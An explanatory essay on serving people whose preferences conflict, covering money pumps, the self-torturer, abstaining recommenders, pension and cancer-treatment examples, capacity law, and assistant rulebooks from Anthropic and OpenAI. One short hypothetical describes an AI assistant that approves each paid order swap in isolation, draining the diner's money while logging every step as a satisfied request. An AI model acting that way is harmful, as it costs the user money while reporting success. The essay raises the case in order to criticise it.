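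Someone also has to choose the order in which options or questions are presented. Joe takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the cafeteria counter. He has the same two options in either arrangement, so Sugden's criterion rates both equally, although the arrangement determines what he eats. The order of a waiter's questions can likewise determine which meal a diner gets. One AI safety researcher has argued that there is no sharp line between helping and manipulating. If so, good intentions don't solve this problem. A helper can vary the order, as it would to test for framing, and let the diner rearrange the list. Otherwise, the order may determine most of the diner's choices, even if the helper leaves every decision to the diner.

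The strategy also fails people who ask for help to avoid deciding. A tired diner who says "you choose" doesn't want to hear the menu again. Sugden's criterion allows for this, since handing over a decision can be one of the options, but it doesn't settle what the helper should bring. For that the helper needs another strategy, such as bringing what the diner would pick from the full menu or what they have enjoyed most. The helper can still let the diner choose the strategy, by asking something like "Your usual, or something you've liked before?", and take the dish back if they change their mind.

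## Avoiding harm when nothing else settles the matter

Suppose the diner has asked for a meal to be waiting at home and isn't answering the phone. The pizza has run out, the diner's past choices don't rank curry against salad, and they have enjoyed the two equally. The helper can't work out which dish is better, but it can still avoid bringing something plainly worse than another available option, such as the same curry at a higher price.

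### What harm means without a ranking

One outcome *dominates* another if it is better on every ranking the person might plausibly hold. A curry for $12 dominates the same curry for $12.03, whatever the diner thinks of curry. A salad for $9 does not dominate a curry for $12, because someone who loves curry may think it worth the extra $3. The test rules out few outcomes, but the helper can use it without knowing which ranking is right, or whether any of them is.

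Johanna Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, discusses a similar principle from Chrisoula Andreou. It forbids any choice, or series of choices, that leads to an outcome worse than an available alternative in one respect and otherwise identical to it. The principle has to cover series because people can reach such an outcome through steps that each look like an improvement.

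Thoma also shows that preferences can identify such outcomes even when they form a cycle. Under the *uncovered-choice rule*, nobody should choose a covered option. One option covers another if the person prefers it to the other and it also beats everything the other beats. Suppose every dish costs $12, and the diner could also end up with the curry for $12.03.

| Outcome | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
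| curry for $12 | pizza, curry for $12.03 | salad |
| pizza for $12 | salad | both curries |
| salad for $12 | both curries | pizza |
| curry for $12.03 | pizza | curry for $12, salad |

The cheaper curry covers the more expensive one because the diner prefers it and it beats pizza. No option covers any of the three $12 dishes. For example, salad beats the $12 curry but doesn't cover it, because the curry beats pizza and salad doesn't. The rule therefore excludes only the more expensive curry.

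Thoma adds that a preference can itself be a mistake. A confusing menu might lead the diner to prefer the $12.03 curry, but they would still pay more for the same food. The helper should then judge each option by what counts for and against it, which here means the food and the price.

### The money pump

Suppose the diner has ordered curry through an app that charges one cent to change an order and shows one alternative at a time.

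| Swap | The diner gives up | The diner gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | curry | salad | 1 cent |
| 2 | salad | pizza | 2 cents |
| 3 | pizza | curry | 3 cents |

In each swap, the diner pays a cent for the dish they always pick from that pair, and the difference is worth more than a cent to them. After three swaps, they have the curry they started with and three cents less. They would accept the same swaps again, and $10 would pay for 333 rounds.

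The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) credits the money-pump argument to Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who published it in 1955. Philosophers mostly use it to argue that cyclical preferences are irrational. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean charges a job candidate $20 for each exchange of one contract for another, until the candidate has the first contract again and is $60 poorer. Someone who foresees the whole series might refuse the first exchange, but according to the encyclopedia, other versions of the pump work even on people who correctly anticipate every offer.

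A helper can run the pump without anyone intending to exploit the diner. Suppose an AI assistant manages the order and makes a change only if the diner prefers the new dish and is willing to pay the fee. All three swaps pass this check, and the assistant logs three satisfied requests, because it makes the mistake of judging each request by itself.

A writer on a discussion forum objects that the diner wanted every swap, so it is unclear why the lost money should count for more than the three improvements. Someone who regards each later preference as their own, as Sugden's responsible person does, may see nothing to correct. But the first and last outcomes differ only in price, so a helper can compare them without taking any view about the dishes. That is a good reason to mention the loss, though not necessarily to prevent it.

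### Stopping the pump

A helper can stop the money pump by recording what the person has held and how much they have paid. Before each paid swap, it checks whether the person would end up with something they had before, but with less money. If so, it refuses to make the swap or warns the person.

Refusing limits the loss because the diner can't return to any dish. With n dishes and a fee of c, they can lose at most (n − 1)c. If the fee is one cent, that is two cents for three dishes and 29 cents for thirty.

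However, the refusal comes late, because by the third swap the diner has already spent two cents and is holding pizza. Refusing that swap saves them a third cent but leaves them with a dish they like less than the curry they started with. If the helper already knows about the cycle, it should warn the diner before the first swap. It can also show all three dishes whenever the diner considers changing, since the diner picks curry from the full menu and so has no reason to swap.

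The rule also interferes when someone has changed their mind. Suppose the diner swaps curry for salad because a vegetarian friend is coming to dinner, and the friend then cancels. Paying another cent to get the curry back closes a loop, but the diner has made no mistake. The helper may be able to tell, because this diner normally picks salad over curry, so swapping back to curry suggests that something has changed. Three swaps that all followed the diner's usual choices would suggest a pump.

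A warning is usually better than a refusal, because it takes only a moment of the diner's time. The helper might say, "This will put you back with the curry, three cents poorer. Do you still want it?" The helper should refuse only if the diner asked in advance for that protection.

People can also reach a dominated outcome without having cyclical preferences. The encyclopedia describes Kay, who can't rank a six-day beach holiday against a two-month painting course, and still can't when the holiday grows to seven days. Kay could swap the seven-day holiday for the course, then the course for the six-day holiday, and lose a day without making a choice that seemed wrong. A helper should therefore look for any return to a worse version of an earlier option, whether or not the person has paid a fee.

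### What happens when researchers exploit people

Experimenters have run money pumps on real people, mostly using *preference reversals*, in which someone chooses one bet but puts a higher price on another. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with a student who had done this with two bets:

- Bet A offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise lost 150.
- Bet B offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and otherwise lost 100.

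The student had chosen B over A all three times, but priced A at 550 points and B at 400. Sarah Lichtenstein talked him through the trades that follow from this. He would buy A for 550, exchange it for B, and sell B for 401, losing 149 points. He saw the point at once and agreed that he might change something, but he couldn't decide what. He was sure he would be happier playing B. Lowering his price for A below 400 would have removed the contradiction, but he said this would be "just to make myself look rational", because he wouldn't be willing to sell A for so little.

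Real losses have a stronger effect. In Chu and Chu (1990), *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, 83 people chose between pairs of bets and named a fair price for each. When someone's prices contradicted their choice, the experimenters put them through a round of losing trades with real money, then repeated the same pair of bets until the contradiction disappeared.

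Braga (2003) reports in *Preference Reversal* that 29 people reversed on the first pair and needed an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Only five of them reversed on the second pair and none on the third. One of the 40 people who had lost money on either of the first two pairs reversed on the third, compared with six of the 43 who had not.

Braga points out that these people never got to play the bets, so which bet they liked made no difference to them. They only had to give answers that would not cost them money. The experiment therefore shows that people quickly learn to avoid this trap, but not that they worked out what they wanted.

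An earlier experiment, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (1985), found a weaker effect. People chose between the bets in six pairs and priced the bets, then repeated both tasks. In one group, the experimenters exploited every reversal once between the two rounds.

| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average gap in price, first run | Average gap in price, second run |
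|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not exploited | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

The exploited group's reversals fell by about a third and the other group's by about a tenth. But the exploited group started higher, and by the second run the two groups reversed almost equally often. The more lasting difference was in the price gaps, which determine how much each reversal costs.

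These experiments are only indirect evidence about someone like the diner, whose choices form a cycle. Braga describes a study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman in which only 10% of 620 reversals came from cyclical choices, while about two-thirds came from pricing the riskier bet too high. Some reversals may also be noise. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalysed earlier data in *Preference Reversals* and found that when people had a financial reason to state their true prices, a model with stable preferences and random errors fitted as well as any model could.

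Outside the laboratory, people rarely get such a clear lesson. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) observes that open money pumps are usually found only in confidence tricks. It suggests that people probably protect themselves with simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers. In the paper's experiment, people traded repeatedly in a market where nobody exploited individual reversals, and the reversals did not decline. A diner whose assistant makes small changes over several months, each for a fee, may never notice the total cost.

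A helper can teach the lesson without taking anyone's money. Loomes and colleagues report that Cherry and Shogren found similar effects when they only described hypothetical money pumps. Exploiting reversals, whether in practice or only hypothetically, also tended to make people value other unlikely prizes less. The helper should therefore check that its warning has not simply put the diner off one of the dishes.

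### The self-torturer

Small steps can also lead a person to an outcome they would reject, even if the steps never bring them back to where they started. The philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994) describes an imaginary man who wears a medical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each setting sends slightly more current through his body than the last, but the increase is too small to feel. Once a week he can try out all the settings, and then he either stays where he was or moves up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, and he can never go back down.

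He prefers every setting to the one below it, because he feels no difference and gains $10,000. If he follows that preference each week, after about 19 years he will have $10 million and be in such pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to setting 0.

Quinn compares this to eating one more bite, which never makes a visible difference to anyone's figure, although many bites do. A helper could do something similar to the diner by making their curry 10 calories richer every week. The diner might prefer each version to the last, but after two years a 900-calorie curry would have 1,940 calories.

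Andreou answers that people sort outcomes into categories such as "great" and "terrible" as well as comparing them with each other, and that a series of choices should not end in a lower category than the person could have reached. The man should therefore stop while his situation is still great, even though he would prefer to go one setting higher. Thoma agrees that the man should judge the series as a whole but doubts that he needs the categories. A setting with a little pain and a good deal of money already covers one with agonising pain, so the uncovered-choice rule excludes the worst settings.

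Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, gives the conventional reply that at least one of the man's preferences must be wrong. Money is worth less to him the more he has, so at some point another $10,000 is no longer worth the extra pain. If the nth payment is worth 100/n units to him and each increase in pain is as bad for him as losing one unit, then every payment after the 100th is worth less than the pain that comes with it.

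- The first move gains him 99 units.
- The hundredth breaks even.
- The hundred-and-first loses him about 0.01 units.
- At setting 1,000 he has gained about 749 units from the money and lost 1,000 to pain, so he is worse off than at 0.

On this view there is a best stopping point that is hard to notice, and there is no cycle. Budolfson also raises a difficulty for the reply. Suppose the man is already at the best point and has only one chance to move up. The extra pain seems insignificant and the $10,000 seems significant, so taking the money may seem reasonable even if he knows it leaves him slightly worse off overall.

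On both accounts, the man should stop somewhere in the middle, but Budolfson doubts that this advice would help him much. Trying out a setting for a few minutes doesn't show him what years of that pain would be like, or what the money would then be worth to him. He can't reliably choose a stopping point at the start, and he may not recognise a good one when he gets there. A plan to stop should therefore allow for revision as he learns more.

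A helper can notice that someone is drifting without knowing which point is best. It can compare this week's curry with the original as well as with last week's, and ask the diner about the total change every few months. It should do this before the change becomes hard to reverse.

### Testing the cautious rules

A helper could follow any of four cautious rules. They give different results for the money pump, the self-torturer and the meal waiting at home.

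| Rule | Money pump | Self-torturer | Meal at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only where all plausible rankings agree | Refuses the first swap | Stops at the first setting where a plausible ranking says to stop | Accepts either dish over no dinner, but can't choose between them |
| Take only steps that the person can reverse | Allows the pump if undoing a swap costs money | Never leaves 0 | Favours a dish the diner can exchange |
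| Keep the current arrangement | Refuses the first swap | Never leaves 0 | Brings nothing |
| Abstain when unsure | Leaves the diner to make the swaps alone | Leaves him to decide alone | Brings nothing |

The first rule resembles the unambiguous choice relation, but it requires agreement among the rankings a person might hold instead of the choices they have made. If the diner ranks the dishes differently on taste, price and health, as in the earlier example, no dish beats another on all three. The rule would still exclude a burnt, overpriced curry if all three rankings placed it below another dish. It can eliminate bad options but rarely identifies the best one, and someone has to decide which rankings are plausible.

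The second rule works only if reversing a step restores everything the person gave up. In the money pump, the diner can undo each swap and get the old dish back, but they can't get the cent back. If the self-torturer could hand back some of the money and turn the device down, that would solve most of his problem.

Keeping the current arrangement makes the outcome depend on the starting point. A diner who happens to be served curry keeps it, even though they would rather have salad. Whoever sets the default then determines the meal, much as the order of a waiter's questions can.

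Participants in the 2019 forum discussion about inconsistent preferences considered a related proposal that AI systems serving many people should make only *Pareto improvements*, which leave someone better off and nobody worse off. One participant's reason was that people dislike being told by an authority what is best for them. A system that maximised total welfare might redistribute property by force, while one limited to Pareto improvements would try to compensate the people who lost out.

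The same participant suggested a stricter version, in which everyone affected must also understand and endorse the change. This seems sensible for small groups, but the participant thought it infeasible for large ones, because almost any action has side effects on many people.

For a single person, the stricter version is practical, provided that they endorse the whole series. In the money pump, the diner understands and endorses each swap on its own. They would probably decline if they understood that the three swaps together would cost them three cents and return them to the same curry.

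### A test of abstaining

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, simulated what happens when a recommender can withhold its advice. In each run, 250 artificial travellers in a city laid out as a grid chose somewhere to go after work, such as a café, a park or a museum. A recommender suggested places, which the travellers could accept or ignore. It learned from their feedback for 59 days, and the researchers measured the results on day 60. A trip's value was the enjoyment it brought minus the cost of getting there.

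The standard recommender ranked places by signals such as popularity and ratings. Each cautious version added one of two tests. The *probability test* allowed a suggestion only if the trip was likely enough to be worth making. The *regret test* allowed one only if the place was not expected to be too much worse than the best one available. If no place passed, the recommender made no suggestion and the traveller chose alone.

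| Recommender | Average value of a trip | Trips not worth making | Advice withheld | Travellers worse off than if choosing alone | Travellers better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% | – | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| Probability test (at least 60%) | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Regret test | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% | 31.3% | 51.8% |
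| Perfect knowledge of tastes | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% | 27.8% | 53.4% |

The standard recommender raised average value slightly but left nearly as many travellers worse off as better off. Travellers who were already good at picking the most valuable option did worse on average with its advice than without it. The regret test left about a fifth fewer travellers worse off and closed about half the gap in average value between the standard recommender and one that knew their tastes perfectly.

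More abstaining was not always better. Uğurel and Yabe give the average value as

pμ + (1 − p)v,

where p is the chance that the recommender finds something to suggest, μ is the average value when it does, and v is the value when people choose alone. A stricter test raises μ but lowers p. Suppose choosing alone is worth 5. A helper that always makes a suggestion, worth 6 on average, achieves 6. One that speaks half the time, with suggestions worth 8, achieves 6.5. One that speaks a tenth of the time, with suggestions worth 9, achieves only 5.4. Uğurel and Yabe prove that, under their assumptions, the best threshold always lies between the two extremes. In the simulation, a probability test of 90% or more suppressed all advice.

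The simulated travellers all went by car, and the model gave every trip a definite value for each of them. The simulation therefore shows that withholding advice can help when a helper is unsure of someone's utilities, but it doesn't test what to do for someone like the diner, who may not have any. The travellers could also always choose for themselves when the recommender gave no advice, which a diner waiting for a delivery can't do.

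### When caution should yield

Doing nothing can harm people too. If the helper can't decide between curry and salad and brings neither, the diner comes home to no dinner. That is worse than either dish on every plausible ranking, so the rule against dominated outcomes requires the helper to bring something. The helper can pick the dish that is easier to exchange, or toss a coin.

A helper that waits for all the rankings to agree may also wait forever. If k rankings were independent and random, they would all agree about a given pair of dishes with probability 1/2^(k − 1), which is 25% for three rankings and about 0.2% for ten. A person's plausible rankings usually agree more often than this, but a helper that considers every ranking it can imagine will almost never act.

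A helper should act despite uncertainty when inaction would do more harm than the worst mistake. Suppose the helper expects the diner to rate either dish between 5 and 8 out of 10, and no dinner at 0. The wrong dish would be at most 3 points worse than the other, while no dinner would be at least 5 points worse than either, so the helper should choose a dish without knowing which is better.

It also should not apply when the person understands where the whole series leads and still wants to go ahead. For example, a diner who enjoys changing their mind may think doing so is worth three cents.

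The hardest cases are those where waiting and acting both have lasting effects. An adviser who can't rank two pension funds for a client shouldn't leave the money in a current account for thirty years. The adviser can put it in whichever fund the client can leave without a fee, and set a date to review the decision.

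## Deciding which strategy to use

The five strategies can lead a helper to bring the same diner different dishes on the same evening. The helper therefore needs an order in which to try them and a way to tell when that order doesn't suit the decision.

### Four questions to settle first

The helper should first look for the cause of the incoherence, because finding it may resolve the problem. For example, a diner whose preferences conflict because they misread the menu only needs to read it again.

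The helper then needs to know the stakes, meaning how bad the worst likely outcome would be and how hard it would be to undo. Stakes have little to do with how difficult a choice feels. Goodman (2021) observes in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that marrying the person you love is a big choice but not necessarily a hard one, while choosing between Italy and Ethiopia for a holiday can be small and still hard. How much the helper checks should depend on the stakes, even when a small choice, like the diner's dinner order, is hard to make.

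Asking also has drawbacks. It takes time, interrupts people, and may lead them to form a preference they didn't have before. These drawbacks are negligible when the diner is at the table, but greater when the diner is driving or in a meeting.

Finally, the person may not want to decide. Someone who says "you choose" about dinner hasn't given the helper permission to make decisions about their pension, and people often withdraw permission once they see what the helper would choose.

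| Question | Dinner | Retirement saving | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do the choices conflict? | Taste, price and health favour different dishes | The person plans to save but prefers to spend on payday | The answer follows the wording |
| What does an error cost? | One meal | Little each month, a lot over decades | Possibly years of life, with no way back |
| What does asking cost? | A minute, or an interruption | An hour a year | Little, unless treatment is urgent |
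| Who wants to decide? | Usually the diner | The saver, with help in keeping to a plan | The patient, with a doctor's advice |

### The default order

For an ordinary decision, a helper can work through these steps and stop as soon as one gives an answer.

1. Set aside any choice that the person disowns as a slip or misunderstanding. If the rest fit one ranking, follow it.
2. Remove any option that is plainly worse than another, such as the same curry at a higher price.
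3. If the person is available and willing to decide, show them everything on offer and do what they say.
4. Otherwise, follow any instruction they have given that covers the occasion.
5. If there is no instruction, provide what they would choose from all the options.
6. If the helper can't predict that choice, provide what they have enjoyed most.
7. If the options still tie, provide the one that is easiest to exchange, and tell the person that it was a tie.

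Steps 3 and 4 come early because they rely on what the person has decided about this kind of occasion, whereas a prediction can be wrong and a score for enjoyment depends on weights that somebody else may have picked. This order is a judgement about which errors matter most. Someone who cares more about how people feel than about how much control they have over their lives would consider enjoyment earlier.

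Some conditions change the order:

- If the decision is serious and hard to undo, the helper should stay at step 3 for as long as it safely can, asking in different words and on different days.
- If the person has asked the helper to hold them to a plan, the plan outranks their latest request, within limits they agreed beforehand.
- If the wording of the menu drives the choice, it probably drives the choice from the full menu as well, so enjoyment should come before step 5.
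- If an interruption would cost more than the likely error, the helper can skip step 3 even when it could reach the person.
- If the helper or its owner profits from one of the answers, someone independent should check what it does from step 5 onwards, where it has the most discretion.

### What to bring the diner

Here are the results for the diner so far.

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking about the conflict | Salad on weekdays, curry at weekends |
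| Full-set choice | Curry |
| Enjoyment, with the meal and the next morning weighted equally | A three-way tie |
| Leaving the choice to the diner | Whatever they order tonight |
| Avoiding harm | Any of the three, but not an overpriced version |

If the diner is at the table, the waiter should bring what they order, even if it's curry on a Wednesday, because "salad on weekdays" was a guide for the helper and the diner never asked anyone to enforce it.

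If the meal has to be waiting at home on a Wednesday, a helper following the diner's instruction would bring salad, and one predicting their choice from the full set would bring curry. The helper should bring salad, because the diner has said what they want on weekdays, while the prediction rests on a choice they may have made on a Saturday. At weekends, both methods give curry. A helper with no instruction should bring curry every day. If the pizza has also run out, the diner's past choices don't rank curry against salad. The helper should then bring salad, because the diner would have ordered it from that menu, and that is enough reason when the decision is only about dinner.

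The helper doesn't need a better reason because a mistake does so little harm. Suppose the helper picks the wrong dish at one dinner in three, and the diner enjoys it 3 points less on a 10-point scale than the right one. The average loss is 1 point per dinner, which is better than asking the diner fifteen questions a night, and the helper can learn from each mistake before the next evening. But this only applies to ordinary mistakes, and if the diner is allergic to nuts, the helper should check the curry every time, however many questions that takes.

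### Someone who plans to save and never does

Suppose a person pays 5% of their salary into a pension. Every January, they tell their adviser they want to pay 10% from February. When February comes, they decide to stay at 5%. The options are the same both times, but the person's choice depends on when the adviser asks.

The adviser first looks for the cause of the conflict. If the form takes an hour, the adviser can fill it in and the conflict disappears. If the saver is paying 20% interest on a credit card, clearing that debt first would be sensible, and the January plan would be the mistake. Suppose neither is true, and the saver simply wants the money right away each payday.

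The extra 5% is £1,500 a year. If it earns 3% a year above inflation, thirty yearly payments grow to about £71,000. Starting a year late costs about £3,500 of that, and starting ten years late costs about £31,000. No single payday matters much, so the drift is easy to miss, as it was for the self-torturer. The adviser should show the saver the total each year as well as the monthly difference.

The strategies lead to different savings rates. Asking the saver in January gives 10%, and letting them choose on payday gives 5%. Ratings of enjoyment would probably favour 5% too, because the saver can rate this month's spending but not a retirement they haven't reached. The most useful approach is to add an option, such as a plan that raises the saver's contributions with each future pay rise and lets them leave at any time.

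Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi reported a test of this idea in *Save More Tomorrow* (2004). At the first company to try it, 78% of the employees who received the offer joined, and their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% in 40 months. The test had no random assignment, so some of them might have saved more anyway. Still, the plan suits this saver because they decide in advance and their take-home pay doesn't have to fall.

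The adviser should propose the plan but enrol the saver only if they agree. They could agree on a week's wait before any cancellation takes effect, so that one expensive month doesn't end the plan. If the saver cancels twice, the adviser should stop treating the January answer as the saver's real preference and ask whether 6% or 7% would suit them better.

### A medical choice that changes with the wording

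Suppose a patient with lung cancer has to choose between surgery and radiation. Barbara McNeil and colleagues used the following figures in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982). The figures are far too old to guide treatment today, but they show the difficulty well.

| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive just after treatment | 90 | 100 |
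| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

When the researchers described the outcomes by how many people lived, 18% of participants chose radiation, compared with 44% when they described the same outcomes by how many died. The wording affected doctors as well as patients.

Our patient chooses surgery on hearing that 90 in 100 people survive it, and radiation on hearing that surgery kills 10 in 100. The doctor can't follow the patient's choice from all the options, because the wording affects that choice too. Enjoyment doesn't help either, since the patient has lived through neither treatment. The doctor could proceed as follows:

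1. Show the patient both descriptions of both treatments, side by side, for all three dates. This may be enough to settle the choice.
2. Find out how long the decision can safely wait, and whether starting with one treatment would leave the other available. If a week's delay is safe, the patient should have the week.
3. Ask what the patient wants the time for, without mentioning the treatments. Someone who hopes to attend a wedding next year has a better chance with radiation. Someone who hopes to see a baby start school in five years has a better chance with surgery.
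4. Ask for the choice again a day or two later, preferably through a colleague who doesn't know the first answer and uses both wordings.

The third step matters because average survival over five years is nearly the same for both treatments. If deaths occur evenly between the dates in the table, the average patient lives for 2.83 of the next five years after surgery and 2.87 after radiation. The treatments differ in when people die, and only the patient can say which years matter most.

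The patient's answer may still change after all this. Goodman draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be *on a par*, meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. The facts then give the person no decisive reason to choose either one. Chang argues that the person can create a reason by committing to an option. Goodman concludes that an AI system can't and shouldn't resolve such a choice, because there is no answer to find until the person commits.

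This is a good argument for leaving the decision to the patient even when more questions would reveal nothing. But the patient's choice doesn't settle much if it changes the next time the question is reworded. The doctor can ask the patient to write down the choice and the reason for it, and should then stop rephrasing the question. If the patient would rather have a recommendation, the doctor can give one openly, with reasons, which is more honest than choosing the wording that produces the answer the doctor prefers.

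### Legal tests

Courts and carers face a related problem when someone can't make a decision for themselves. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs these cases. Under the Act, courts and carers must presume that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that they can't. Someone lacks capacity for a particular decision only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice.

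Incoherent preferences alone don't meet this test. The lung cancer patient reacts to wording the same way healthy people and doctors do, which doesn't give anyone the right to decide for them. If the patient couldn't retain or weigh the figures, others would first have to take all practicable steps to help.

When someone does lack capacity, anyone deciding for them must act in their best interests. The Act provides a checklist rather than a definition of "best interests". The decision-maker must consider whether the person may regain capacity and whether something less restrictive would work as well. They must also involve the person as far as possible, take account of the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and consult carers where practicable. The list overlaps with several of the five strategies but doesn't rank them.

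The checklist gives judges a lot of freedom. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), doctors wanted to amputate the infected foot of a 73-year-old man who lacked capacity and firmly refused the operation. They expected him to die without it. The judge gave great weight to the man's wishes and ruled that forcing the operation on him would not be in his best interests. Another judge could have applied the same checklist and given more weight to prolonging his life.

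The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Kingdom ratified in 2009, instead requires respect for a person's "rights, will and preferences". In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention rejected best-interests decisions for adults. If nobody can determine what a person wants, even after significant efforts, the committee says decisions should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences". A decision-maker using this test asks what the person would want and can't overrule that answer for the person's own good.

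The convention doesn't settle what happens when will and preferences conflict. For example, someone who has always been careful with money may want to give it all away during a manic episode. The psychiatrist George Szmukler argued in 2019 that a person's will consists of their lasting values and commitments, while their preferences are what they want at the moment, and that the will should usually prevail. The objection is that this could in effect bring back the best-interests standard, because whoever identifies the lasting will can overrule what the person is now saying.

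Szmukler's distinction fits the saver quite well if saving is a lasting commitment, although the saver has capacity and nobody could impose the plan on them. It doesn't help with the diner, whose cycle may be as lasting as any of their values.

### Rules for AI assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should treat users. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, set out five things that Anthropic's model Claude should consider:

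- what the person is asking for now
- the goals behind the request
- standards they would take for granted
- their right to make decisions about their own life
- their long-term wellbeing

Askell and colleagues say Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous and avoid guessing too much about what someone "really" wants. But they also consider it a fault to ask more questions than a simple task needs. They don't treat being unhelpful as automatically safe, which fits the case of the diner who comes home to find no dinner.

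OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. It did so because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the Model Spec's five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

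*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's example of a request that a person may regret, an angry email. The model can point out consequences and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". An assistant that followed this rule would remind the saver of their January plan on payday but wouldn't raise the contribution by itself.

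The rule is less clear for someone who has asked for a limit, like the diner who asks in the afternoon not to be allowed curry and then orders it at eight. In the previous version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave priority to a later instruction over an earlier one with the same authority. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged since then. Under a literal reading, the assistant should order the curry, perhaps after mentioning the earlier request. A developer who wants to let people bind themselves would have to build that in separately.

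Both companies rely on what a person would endorse after reflection. This works for the angry email, because most people who reflect on it reach the same view and keep it, but not for a diner who reflects on all four choices and endorses every one. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The documents describe what the companies are aiming for, not necessarily how their models behave now. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

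These questions now affect what people buy. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through accounts that users connect (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, December 2026). An agent that orders dinner for the diner has to pick a dish, decide whether to interrupt the diner, and avoid paying for a series of swaps that leads back to the first dish. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the general task as filling in missing details while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

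Fixed rules are useful when an agent has access to someone's bank account. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to rules, but they favour rules when errors are severe, when judgement may be unreliable, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. All three can apply to such an agent. The user might let it choose any dinner under £20, but require confirmation for anything that costs more or can't be refunded.

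### Judging an assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging every AI system by norms for its role instead of by people's preferences. A general-purpose assistant would have to meet the ideal of a good assistant, and a system with a narrow job would have to meet the standards for that job. Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate its norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still let a system learn a reward function for narrow tasks where people are willing to measure their different values on one scale.

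A helper who follows role norms doesn't have to find out what the diner wants most, which no helper can do. A waiter can do the job well whether or not any ranking fits the diner's orders, and other people can check this without knowing what the diner wants. Role norms also explain why helpers should respond differently to similar patterns. A pension adviser should point out a slow drift over several years, but a waiter who kept a running total of the diner's calories would be intruding.

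A role's norms may still not cover every case. A helper can't follow "Bring what the diner orders" when the diner is away and hasn't ordered, so the helper still needs something like steps 4 to 7. A general assistant also has several roles at once, and their norms differ. If the diner mentions their cholesterol while ordering, the assistant has to decide whether to respond as a waiter or a nurse would.

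Negotiating the norms may be the hardest part. A restaurant might want a norm that lets assistants recommend its most profitable dish, diners would probably object, and a developer who takes a share of each sale has its own interest. Judging an assistant by agreed norms therefore shifts part of the problem from the diner's conflicting choices to a conflict between people, who can at least argue their case.

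### Signs that a strategy is failing

A helper may choose a reasonable strategy and still get it wrong, so it should watch what happens afterwards.

| Sign | Possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The person sends things back or exchanges them | The helper is predicting from old choices or from a different menu | Let the person choose from everything available |
| The person regrets the result | They lacked information, or the wording swayed them | Explain the options better before the next choice |
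| The person depends on the helper more and more | The helper is replacing their judgement | Return some decisions to them, with support |
| The person repeatedly overrides the helper | The helper has misread the cause, or their tastes have changed | Stop deciding for them and go back to the four questions |

If the diner's preferences form a cycle, the diner would agree to swap any dish the helper brings for some other dish. The helper should therefore count a swap as a reversal only if the diner asks for it without prompting.

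Regret can also follow a good decision. A patient who fully understood the risks of surgery and chose it may regret it if it goes badly, but that doesn't show that the doctor should have handled the choice differently. A complaint like "Nobody told me about the first month" is more worrying. The helper should ask what the person would have needed to know at the time.

Growing dependence is hard to judge because people often have good reasons to delegate. Askell and colleagues accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. A diner who hasn't read a menu for a year may be happy to let someone else order, but a saver who no longer knows what they pay into their pension, or why, will be in trouble if their adviser retires. The helper can ask now and then whether the person is happy with the arrangement,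 and check that they could still manage without it.

Overrides are the easiest sign to count. Suppose the diner normally overrides one dinner in ten. If that rate hasn't changed, the chance of five or more overrides in the next twenty dinners is only about 4%, so a helper that sees five should look for a new cause. A low count is good news only if overriding is easy, because a diner who has to go through six screens to change a dish may eat the curry even when they would prefer something else.
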